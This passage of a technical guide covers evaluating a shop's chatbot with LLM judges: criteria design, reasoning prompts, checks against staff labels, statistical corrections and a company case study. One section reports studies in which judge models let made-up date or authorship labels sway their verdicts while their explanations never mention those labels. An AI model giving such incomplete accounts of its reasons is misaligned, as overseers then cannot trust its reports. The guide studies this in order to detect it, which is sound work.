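If the judge already applies a criterion the way staff do, adding more text to the prompt can't improve its judgments much and may make it too strict. The shop should therefore start with a short prompt, read the judge's mistakes, and add a rule or an example when the same mistake keeps coming up. After each change, it should count how many replies the judge wrongly passes and how many it wrongly fails in a separate sample that staff have labelled.

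Examples work best in pairs, with one that just meets the criterion and one that just misses it, like the two in the shop's final prompt. As with graded samples, the judge may copy their surface features, so the shop should vary their length and subject. The experiment on exam answers can't show how much the examples helped, because the longer prompts added examples and instructions together.

### One criterion per call or all at once

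A judge can score a reply differently on one criterion when it scores others at the same time. Padolsey reports that one model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, but 4 when it scored other criteria too. This single case shows that the effect can be large, but not how common it is.

A larger test found little overall difference in accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared separate calls with one call for the whole rubric, on about 5,000 judgments per judge:

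| Judge | Change in accuracy with the whole rubric | Verdicts that changed | Verdicts that changed when the whole-rubric prompt ran twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 points | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 points | 22.6% | 12.1% |

The last column uses a 10% sample of the outputs. Random variation therefore explains roughly half or more of the changed verdicts, and the switch between formats explains the rest.

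Luna's and Gemini's gains came entirely from one dataset of learner essays. When that dataset is excluded, both did slightly worse with the whole rubric, though the differences could be due to chance. Even on the essays, the effect varied by criterion. Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% for syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% for cohesion.

Neither format is clearly better, then, but the shop shouldn't switch between them partway through a comparison.

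#### Halo effects

Separate calls help prevent halo effects, but LLM judges may be less prone to these than people are. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured how closely a rater's scores for different traits moved together, beyond what the essays explained. On one set of essays, the median for the LLM judges was 0.19, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On another set, the LLM median was 0.37, while the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. No LLM judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human rater on either set.

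#### The order of the criteria

Padolsey also found that judges' clarity scores were about 3.5% lower when they rated clarity last than when they rated it earlier. A score of 4.0 would fall to about 3.9. If the shop uses the same order for both bots, this probably won't affect which one wins. But it could matter if the shop changes the order between two versions of the prompt, or compares its bot's clarity score with its politeness score. Shuffling the order for each reply spreads the effect over all the criteria.

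In the same tests, scoring several criteria together tended to lower the scores for bad traits such as sexism. The models date from early 2025, so newer judges may behave differently. Still, the shop should use a separate call for its most serious check, which is whether the reply stays within the refund policy.

### Finding criteria by comparing outputs

Designers often struggle to list what matters until they see two outputs side by side. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, used this idea to improve ratings:

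1. Several different models answer the same question.
2. The judge compares their answers, turns the differences into criteria, and gives the criteria weights that add up to 100.
3. The judge rates each new answer on its own, using those criteria and weights.

The researchers also added a baseline answer to the prompt, along with the judge's earlier assessment of it. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the results were:

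| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rating without listed criteria | 56.9% |
| Judge lists criteria without comparing answers | 61.3% |
| Judge compares answers from one model | 59.7% |
| Judge compares answers from several models | 64.7% |
| Several models, plus a baseline answer | 69.6% |

Comparing answers helped only when they came from different models, perhaps because one model's answers are too similar to learn much from. Adding the baseline answer raised accuracy by 4.9 points, more than the 3.4 points gained by comparing different models' answers instead of listing criteria directly. The full method also raised accuracy by 11 to 15 points for three other judges.

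The comparison happens once per question, so testing another bot takes only one rating per reply. But each question gets its own criteria, which makes scores hard to compare between questions. If one question's criteria are mostly about tone and another's mostly about accuracy, an 8 means different things for each.

The shop could use a simpler version. Staff read pairs of replies to 30 questions, without knowing which bot wrote which, and note why they prefer one. They then turn the common reasons into a single set of criteria for all the remaining questions.

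### How criteria go wrong

#### They overlap

Suppose the shop averages scores for "clear", "concise", "easy to follow" and "accurate". The first three measure nearly the same thing:

| | Clear | Concise | Easy to follow | Accurate | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.25 |
| Reply B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.50 |

Reply A wins because its style counts three times. If the shop merges the first three criteria into one, A averages 3.5 and B averages 4.0, so B wins.

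Overlap can be hard to distinguish from a halo effect, since both make scores rise and fall together. To check, the shop can score the same replies again with one criterion per call. If two scores become much less alike, one was probably influencing the other. If they stay alike, the criteria probably overlap, or good replies tend to do well on both.

#### They reward what is easy to check

It's easier to check whether a reply contains a link than whether the link solves the customer's problem. But if the criterion only requires a link, developers can raise the pass rate from 70% to 100% without making customers any better off, by ending every reply with a link to the help page.

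Before using a criterion, the shop should try to write a bad reply that passes it. If that is easy, the criterion needs another condition, such as "The link must lead to a page about the customer's problem." Staff should also read some passing replies after each new version of the bot, because a criterion that used to work may stop working once developers tune the bot to pass it.

#### The designer wrote them after seeing the results

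A designer who knows which bot is winning can choose criteria that favor it, even without meaning to. Suppose the two bots are equally good and the shop tries ten independent criteria, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant lead for the new bot by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. If the shop reports only that criterion, the new bot will wrongly appear better.

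Designers should still read some outputs before they write criteria, because that is how they find out what goes wrong. The shop can use 50 of its 200 questions to develop the criteria, with the bots' names hidden, and then fix the wording and the weights before it scores the other 150. If staff find a serious problem in those 150, they should report it and add a criterion for the next evaluation, but leave the current scores unchanged.

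## Asking the judge for its reasoning

Asking a judge to explain its verdict can serve three purposes. Writing out its reasoning may make the verdict more accurate. An explanation can also show staff what is wrong with a reply, and a set of explanations can reveal gaps in the criteria. A prompt that serves one of these purposes may not serve the others.

### Before or after the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. The judge's reasoning can therefore change its verdict only if the reasoning comes first.

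To get the reasoning first, the shop could end the prompt for its policy check like this:

> Does the policy allow everything the reply promises? First compare each promise with the policy in two or three sentences. Then write YES or NO on a new line.

To get the verdict first, it would replace the last two sentences:

> Write YES or NO. Then explain your answer in two or three sentences on a new line.

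Reasoning models complicate this because they reason before they answer, often in text the user can't see. Even with the second prompt, such a judge reasons before giving its verdict, and the separate explanation it writes may not match that reasoning.

The best-known early experiment on this is by Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*. They had ChatGPT rate 1,600 news summaries and averaged 20 runs for each rating. The table shows the correlation with human ratings for four ways of ending the prompt:

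| Prompt asks for | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a score | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| An answer in any form | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| A rating, then an explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| An analysis, then a rating | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

Asking the judge to analyse before rating did best on three of the four qualities. Asking it to explain its rating afterwards also beat asking only for a score, even though the explanation couldn't have influenced the rating. Chiang and Lee suggest that when the prompt requires an explanation, the model tends to choose a rating that is easier to justify.

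Another possibility is that demanding only a score is a bad prompt. When the model could answer in any form, it still mostly gave a number without any reasoning, yet the average correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.43, about half of the gain from analysing first. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) later found that asking for an explanation had a negligible effect on several models' ratings of stories.

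### When reasoning hides a close call

Reasoning can make a score less informative if the shop uses the probability-weighted mean grade. The earlier reply had a mean of 4.4, from a 0.6 probability of a 4 and a 0.4 probability of a 5. If the judge reasons first, it may give "4" a probability of 0.98 when it starts with the missing returns address, or "5" a probability of 0.97 when it starts with the friendly tone. The shop would then have to average several runs to find out that the reply was between a 4 and a 5.

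Wang and colleagues measured this effect in their experiment on mean grades. When GPT-4o rated responses from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its probabilities was about 0.8 grades without reasoning and 0.3 with it. The next table shows how often each judge's mean favored the better response, first with a brief explanation before the judgment and then without one:

| Judge | Rate each response alone | Score both together | Choose the better one |
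|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% / 88.0% | 87.1% / 87.6% | 88.6% / 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% / 79.3% | 72.1% / 76.8% | 74.2% / 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8% / 72.1% | 68.1% / 71.0% | 63.9% / 59.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6% / 75.2% | 70.5% / 70.8% | 69.7% / 48.8% |

Removing the reasoning helped every judge that gave scores, though sometimes only slightly. Most of the benefit depends on using the mean grade rather than the most likely one. When responses were rated alone, removing the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points with the mean, but only 1.4 with the most likely grade. GPT-4o's most likely grade became slightly less accurate.

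The three smaller judges needed reasoning to choose between two responses. Without it, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. That is worse than guessing, so the short prompt probably didn't work properly with that model. When asked to score both responses instead, Prometheus reached 80.9% without reasoning. Writing two scores may itself act as a small reasoning step.

### Reasoning models as judges

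None of those four judges was a reasoning model. More recent experiments use models that can switch reasoning on and off, which gives a cleaner comparison. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested three small Qwen3 models as judges of paired responses. These are the results for the largest, with 4 billion parameters:

| Task | No reasoning | No reasoning, with rubric | No reasoning, with reference | Reasoning | Compute with reasoning |
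|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 1.47× |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 70.3% | 78.8% | 1.87× |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 90.0% | 87.7% | 1.50× |
| Maths and coding | 77.1% | 78.5% | 85.7% | 96.1% | 2.45× |

Reasoning helped most when the judge had to work something out. It added 19 points in maths and coding but only one in ordinary chat, where there was little room to improve. On safety, a rubric worked better than reasoning because it spelled out what a proper refusal looks like, and a judge can't derive that kind of rule by thinking longer.

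Reasoning also made the judge more consistent. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the responses were swapped rose from 83% to 91%. But the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on difficult chat and safety both with and without reasoning.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. The gains were again largest in maths and coding, where they also took the least extra computation. Reasoning helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy. Larger models had less to gain because they were already more accurate without reasoning, so results from small models may overstate the benefit for today's strongest judges.

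Zhang and colleagues read individual cases and found that reasoning helped when a verdict required checking steps, was redundant when the answer was obvious, and did harm when it brought in irrelevant considerations. Reasoning might help the shop's judge work out whether 2 April is within 30 days of 3 March, but add nothing when a reply is blank. It could also lead the judge to fail a correct refusal because some country's consumer law allows longer returns.

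The extra cost of reasoning depends on how the shop pays. Suppose a prompt has 400 tokens, the verdict is one token, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. A call without reasoning costs the same as 405 input tokens. Adding 300 tokens of reasoning raises that to 1,905, or 4.7 times as much. Zhang and colleagues propose training a router, a program that decides which cases get reasoning within a fixed budget. The shop could start more simply by using reasoning only for the checks where it improves agreement with staff.

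### Why a reference answer can replace reasoning

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that lowering the reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency, which seems to conflict with these gains. But their judges could compare each answer with a verified one instead of solving the problem. The judges also reasoned at both settings, so the experiment didn't test judging without reasoning.

Yamauchi and colleagues tested reasoning with and without this kind of help. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4o's average score and human scores:

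| Prompt includes | Score only | Reasoning, then score |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

Asking the judge for its reasoning made no difference when the judge had clear criteria, and helped most when it had neither criteria nor a reference answer. But even with criteria, reasoning could still make the judge more consistent. On EvalBiasBench, with criteria but no reference answer, agreement between repeated runs (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.647 without reasoning to 0.869 with it.

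The Qwen3 results also fit this pattern. In maths and coding, a reference answer improved the judge about 45% as much as reasoning did. Another model wrote the reference answers, so verified ones might have helped more.

Verdicts on difficult cases can still change with reasoning effort. On the 47 exam answers that Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges disagreed on most, 13.5% of verdicts changed between the two settings, but accuracy moved by only 0.3 points because the changes mostly cancelled out. For graded rubrics and checklists, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that higher reasoning effort changed the figures but not its main conclusions.

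The shop can often do the missing work itself. For example, a program can calculate the refund deadline and put it in the prompt, so the judge doesn't have to count days. This takes less compute than having the judge reason, and the program won't miscount.

### Does the explanation give the real reason?

A convincing explanation can leave out what actually changed the verdict. To test this, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six judges pairs of responses with made-up labels. One label, for example, put a response in 2025 and the other in 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the responses. The table shows the results for 100 pairs of creative writing:

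| Judge | Shift towards the response labelled 2025 | Explanations that mention the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 points | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 points | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku chose a response far more often when that response had the newer date, but never gave the date as a reason. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), likewise found that labels shifted verdicts and that the judges' explanations never mentioned the labels.

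A judge's explanation can also mention a feature that had little effect on the verdict. On factual questions, the author's supposed ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3's explanations, but swapping that label shifted its choices by only 3 points.

The judges in this experiment are now fairly old, and they gave a verdict first, then a brief reason. Asking for the reasoning first might produce more complete explanations, but the experiment didn't test that. A date can be a fair consideration for a factual question, since old answers can become wrong, but an honest explanation should still mention it.

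#### Collecting the evidence first

One possible remedy is to make the judge write down its evidence before it gives a verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this with five small open models. The judges first wrote notes on each summary, with supporting quotations. They then scored the summaries using only those notes, which they couldn't change.

Most of the tests used two summaries with the same content in different words, one labelled as the work of an LLM and the other as the work of older software. The researchers first gave the judges the wrong labels and then revealed the right ones. The judges changed their verdicts 76–85% of the time with an ordinary prompt, but only 5–22% of the time with the fixed notes.

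Some of this improvement probably comes from ties. Without labels, the judges with fixed notes called a tie on 82–94% of the equal pairs, while those with the ordinary prompt almost never did. Those ties were correct, but they leave few verdicts for a label to change. The experiment doesn't show how well the method works when one summary is clearly better, and it gives no confidence intervals.

Listing criteria in the prompt was not enough. The judges changed their verdicts 76–82% of the time, and padding swayed them more than it did with the ordinary prompt. The version that Tapwal and colleagues print still asks for the verdict before the explanation, which may be why it helped so little.

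The shop could use one call to copy out every promise in a reply and a second call to compare those promises with the policy. Staff could then check the copied passages. If the first call misses a promise, the second can't catch it. The shop should test this on replies with several promises, especially those with a false promise near the end.

### Testing an explanation

To find out whether the feature in an explanation really affects the verdict, the shop can change that feature and run the judge again. Suppose the judge fails 40 replies and says each time that the reply promises a refund after day 30. For each reply, staff make one copy without the late refund and another that keeps it but has a different greeting. The results might be:

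| What the judge sees | Replies that now pass |
|---|---|
| The original again | 2 of 40 |
| The copy with a different greeting | 3 of 40 |
| The copy without the late refund | 34 of 40 |

Here the false promise clearly matters. Rerunning the originals shows how many verdicts change by chance, and changing the greeting shows whether any edit would have the same effect. If removing the promise changed only 12 verdicts and a new greeting changed 10, the explanations would be a poor guide to the judge's behavior.

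The explanations for the six replies that still fail may have been true, because a reply can have two faults, each serious enough to fail it. Staff should read the new explanations and repeat the test on whatever fault they describe.

This test can miss an influence that no explanation mentions. If the shop suspects its judge favors long replies, it has to vary the replies' length while keeping their promises the same, as Marioriyad and colleagues varied the labels.

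An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't give the real cause of the verdict. Staff can check a claim that a reply offers a refund on day 34, for example, by reading the reply. The explanation can even be right when the verdict is wrong. Jeong and colleagues found that in some comparisons, judges described a flaw in a response but chose that response anyway. An explanation's claims only have to be accurate to help staff find faults in replies, but they would also have to be complete to show that a judge is unbiased.

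### Using critiques to revise the prompt

Husain's procedure, which he calls "critique shadowing", uses written explanations from both the expert and the judge. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* sets it out in detail:

1. One expert passes or fails about 30 varied outputs and writes a critique of each. The expert keeps going until new outputs stop revealing new kinds of failure.
2. The developer puts some of these outputs in the judge's prompt, together with the expert's verdicts and critiques.
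3. The judge assesses other outputs, writing its critique before its verdict.
4. The expert assesses the same outputs, and the developer compares the two sets of critiques.
5. The developer revises the prompt and repeats the comparison until the judge and the expert agree often enough.

The critiques should be detailed enough for a new employee to understand. In an example from Honeycomb, a user asked for the slowest trace (the record of one request passing through a system). The critique was that the query found the longest duration but didn't group results by trace, so it couldn't show which trace was slowest. A critique of just "wrong query" would be too vague to help the judge much. Husain also warns against leaving out background information that the expert used, since the judge may need it to reach the same verdict.

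For the shop's policy check, a comparison might look like this:

| Reply | Expert | Judge | Change to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| On day 34: "Send them back and we'll see what we can do." | Fail. The customer will expect a refund. | Pass. The reply doesn't promise a refund. | Add a rule that inviting a late return counts as a promise. |
| For shoes bought on 15 May: "You have until 14 June." | Pass. That is 30 days. | Fail. That is 31 days. | Calculate the deadline with a program and add it to the prompt. |
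| On day 40: "No. It's too late." | Pass. The policy doesn't allow a refund. | Fail. The reply is rude. | Tell the judge to ignore tone in this check. |

Without the critiques, the shop would know only that the judge was wrong three times. The critiques suggest three different repairs, but they may not give the judge's real reasons, so the shop should rerun the same replies after each repair. If the verdict doesn't change, the shop should look for another cause.

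The critiques can also change the expert's mind. Phillip Carter, the expert at Honeycomb, said that reading the judge's reasoning made him realise he "wasn't being consistent" about some edge cases. This is useful, but agreement can then rise because experts have changed their standards to match the judge's. The shop's expert should therefore record a verdict and critique before seeing the judge's. If the expert then adopts a new rule, the shop should also apply it to the earlier replies, so that all verdicts follow the same standard.

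Husain reports that the process worked at Honeycomb, but he doesn't compare it with a version without the critiques, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the critiques rather than the expert's verdicts or the repeated revisions. The shop could find out by testing two prompts on replies it hasn't used before, one with the expert's critiques in the examples and one with only the verdicts.

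## Checking the judge against human labels and correcting its results

A judge's explanation can sound right when its verdict is wrong. Before the shop relies on the judge, it has to compare the verdicts with people's:

1. Take a random sample of replies from both bots, say 300.
2. Have at least two members of staff label each reply separately. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict, which could sway them, or know which bot wrote the reply.
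3. Split the labelled replies at random into a tuning part and a test part, and revise the prompt using only the tuning part.
4. Decide how accurate the judge has to be, and then run the finished judge on the test part.
5. Report how many good replies the judge fails and how many bad replies it passes, as two separate figures.
6. Repeat the check when the judge model, the prompt or the kind of reply changes.

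*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* also recommends setting the required accuracy in advance and checking the judge again whenever its provider updates the model.

The shop has to keep the test part out of tuning, because tuning a prompt on a set of replies inflates its measured accuracy on those replies. Suppose the shop tries 20 prompts on the same 100 replies, and each prompt is really 85% accurate. If their errors are unrelated, the best of them will score about 91% by luck. If the judge does badly on the test part and the shop revises the prompt again, it needs new labels for the next test.

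Two judges with the same accuracy can make very different errors, so it's important to report wrongly failed and wrongly passed replies separately. Suppose 180 of 200 replies are good. One judge fails 16 good replies and passes 4 bad ones, while another fails 2 good replies and passes 18 bad ones. Both are 90% accurate, but the first catches 16 of the 20 bad replies and the second catches only 2. Using a stronger chatbot as the judge may not help catch more bad replies, since AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* found that a model's Elo rating didn't predict how well it rejected invalid outputs.

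### Choosing which replies to label

A random sample may contain few bad replies, so it is tempting to label equal numbers of replies that the judge passed and failed. Suppose the judge passed 800 of 1,000 replies and failed 200, and staff label 100 from each group:

| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff say good | 91 | 19 |
| Staff say bad | 9 | 81 |

Each labelled reply that the judge passed represents eight replies, and each one it failed represents two. With those weights, the judge passes 728 of 766 good replies (95%) and fails 162 of 234 bad ones (69%). The unweighted rates are 83% for good replies (91 of 110) and 90% for bad ones (81 of 90), which make the judge look stricter than it is.

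### When people disagree

Staff make mistakes too, which limits how closely any judge can match their labels. Suppose each person labels 90% of replies correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. Two people then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of replies. A perfect judge would agree with each of them on only 90%, and a judge that reached 82% would agree with them as often as a colleague does. If the shop uses the majority label of three people, a perfect judge would agree with that label on 97% of replies.

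Extra labels help less when both answers are defensible, because neither labeler has made a mistake. Staff can also share a bias, which Feng and colleagues give as a reason to test judges for consistency, without human labels. But a judge that consistently and wrongly allows refunds after 60 days would do well on such a test.

#### The Alternative Annotator Test

There is no obvious level of agreement at which a judge is good enough to replace people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with the people it would replace. Their test needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 examples.

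At the shop, three members of staff would label 100 replies. The shop then sets aside one person's labels and checks whether that person or the judge is closer to the other two on each reply. Suppose the judge is closer on 7 replies, the person is closer on 12, and they are equally close on 81. The judge is then at least as good on 88 replies. The shop repeats this for the other two people and averages the three results. Calderon and colleagues call this average the judge's advantage probability. The test itself checks statistically whether the judge does as well as most of the annotators, with some allowance for its lower cost.

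The researchers tried six LLMs and four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one LLM passed with at least one technique. A designer still can't assume that a particular judge will pass, because only one of the many combinations had to succeed on each dataset. Passing also shows only that the judge labels about as well as the staff do. If all three staff members misread the refund policy, a judge that misreads it the same way will pass.

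### Correcting the pass rate

If the shop knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, it can correct the pass rate. It needs two figures from the labelled sample:

- Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes.
- Specificity is the share of bad replies that the judge fails.

In these terms, the earlier formula for a judge's pass rate is:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × sensitivity + (1 − true pass rate) × (1 − specificity)

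Solving for the true pass rate gives:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, and passes 80% of the new bot's replies and 74% of the old bot's. The corrected rates are:

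- New bot: (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65 = 76.9%
- Old bot: (0.74 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.65 = 67.7%

Both rates fall, and the gap between the bots grows from 6 points to 9.2. Although this judge is lenient, it overstates quality only when fewer than about 86% of replies are good. Above that, it understates quality because there are few bad replies to pass by mistake and many good ones to fail.

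The correction is accurate only if the error rates are. If the shop used the unweighted figures from the labelling example, a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.90, it would wrongly put the new bot's corrected pass rate at 96%.

#### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Both the observed rate and the two error rates come from samples, so the interval has to include the uncertainty in all three. Write p for the observed pass rate on n replies and θ for the corrected rate. The sensitivity q₁ comes from m₁ good replies, and the specificity q₀ comes from m₀ bad ones. The standard error is then approximately:

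√(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge assesses 200 of the new bot's replies, and the labelled sample contains 100 good replies and 100 bad ones. The standard error of the corrected rate is 0.053, so the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 87%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 74% to 86%, around the uncorrected 80%. Lee and colleagues add an adjustment for small samples, which widens the corrected interval to 66% to 88%.

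Running the judge on more replies reduces only part of this uncertainty. Even with unlimited replies, the interval would extend 6 points either way, because the shop has labelled only 200 of them. In an example by Lee and colleagues, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 and passes 30% of outputs. Narrowing the whole interval to less than 10 points then takes about 200 labels, however many outputs the judge assesses.

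#### When to skip the judge

Suppose staff label 200 random replies from the new bot and the shop ignores the judge. If 77% are good, the interval is ±5.8 points. That is slightly narrower than the interval from using the judge on unlimited replies, so the judge adds nothing for this one question.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge does better than the same number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85% when half of the outputs are good, and above about 93% when 90% are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

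The shop may also be able to reuse the judge's error rates for the next version of the bot. With human labels alone, every version needs a new sample. Reuse works even if the next version has a different share of good replies, as long as the judge passes the same share of good replies as before and the same share of bad ones.

### When the correction makes things worse

That condition often fails. In the earlier example, the judge passed a larger share of the new bot's bad replies because they were fluent, so the new bot had the higher pass rate, 79% against 75.5%, even though it was worse. If the shop corrects both rates with the old bot's error rates, it gets 76% and 70%, which widens the worse bot's lead from about 4 points to 6.

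Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows the same failure with real models. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers, so he could check the estimates against the truth. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points with Mistral Large as the judge, and 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
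| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good answers from bad. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In biology, J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

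Using each model's own error rates removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, did better. It starts from human labels on a sample of each system's outputs and uses the judge only to adjust them. Suppose staff pass 76% of a labelled sample of the new bot's replies, while the judge passes 81% of the same sample and 80% of all the bot's replies. The estimate is:

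76% + λ × (80% − 81%)

When the judge is poor, the weight λ is close to 0, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. If λ is 1, the result is 75%. The method needs labels for every bot, and Lee and colleagues warn that it can be biased if the share of good outputs in the labelled sample differs from the share in the rest.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them, with intervals. A large difference is a clear warning against using the same error rates for both systems, but a small one doesn't guarantee that doing so is safe. In maths, the interval for the difference included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates still gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

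Some failures are obvious from the result. If the judge with a specificity of 0.70 passed only 25% of a bot's replies, the corrected pass rate would be −8%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but in a large one it means the judge's error rates don't apply to that bot.

#### Finding out why the errors differ

A statistical model can show which features of an output affect the judge's scores differently from people's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Skewed Score* uses a Bayesian regression to predict each score from properties of the grader, such as whether it is a person or an LLM, and of the output, such as its length and which model wrote it. The shop could use this kind of regression to estimate how much an extra 50 words raises the chance of a pass from the judge and from staff. If the effect is larger for the judge, the judge has a length bias relative to the staff. The same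 regression estimates the difference between the bots and gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the judge's answers. In its model, people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality, but features such as length or formatting also affect the judge's score. The method estimates those effects from a small set of human labels, then predicts how people would have answered. This improved agreement with human ratings for six judges on two benchmarks.

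### When failures are rare

A judge with low error rates can still give mostly false alarms. Suppose it screens 100,000 replies, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad. It catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones:

| | Bad replies | Good replies |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 |

The judge is right about 98% of all replies, but only 95 of its 2,093 flags are correct, a precision of about 4.5%. For half of its flags to be correct, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 1,000 good replies.

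Correcting the rate doesn't help much here either. If the shop estimated a false-alarm rate of 1.5% from its labelled sample when it was really 2%, the corrected share of bad replies would be 0.6%, six times the true share. A random sample of 200 replies also has an 82% chance of containing no bad ones, so the shop usually can't use it to check whether the judge catches them.

#### The MagicSchool study

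*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of LLM judges at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve teachers and students. The judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second LLM judge reviewed those failures and did not confirm 94% of them. The second judge can also be wrong, but the company's analysts clearly had far too many reported failures to read.

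The team made three changes across 21 checks:

- Repeated runs. For most checks, a response now fails only if the same judge fails it on every run, up to a maximum of five. The runs stop at the first pass, so most responses need only about one call.
- A choice of judge model for each check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many questions of tone and writing, and GPT-5.4 on structure and maths.
- Softer rubrics. The new rubrics reserve a fail for clear violations, or for ones that dominate the response. The old flattery rubric could fail any response with three phrases of praise close together, even if the praise was specific and came with corrections.

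The team compared the old and new versions on 2,482 invented test cases. It also wrote 570 cases with severe, obvious failures, to make sure that the judges didn't become too lenient:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the test cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught by the weakest check | 73.3% | 100% |

Analysts now have about one-fiftieth as many flags to read, and about half of those are right. The exact improvement is less certain, because the team tuned the judges on the same test cases it used to measure them. It also checked all the new flags by hand but used fixed rules for some of the old ones. The team made the three changes together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

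The severe cases don't show whether the judges still catch moderate failures, which the new rules are most likely to miss. If a judge catches a bad reply 95% of the time and its runs are independent, it would catch only 77% of bad replies when five fails in a row are required. Real runs share errors, so the rule would miss fewer bad replies than this, but it would also prevent fewer false alarms. The smallest set of severe cases also had only 12 examples, and catching all 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

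The softer rubrics go against the usual advice to split a judgment into narrow checks. For 11 of the 21 checks, the team stopped failing a response over any single item on a list and instead asked the judge about the response as a whole. Each extra item gives the judge another chance to fail a good response, as the earlier arithmetic on combining checks showed. Five other judges checked responses against long lists of instructions. Even their best versions flagged between 2% and 21% of the test cases, and the team is still working on them.

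### When the judge is too harsh

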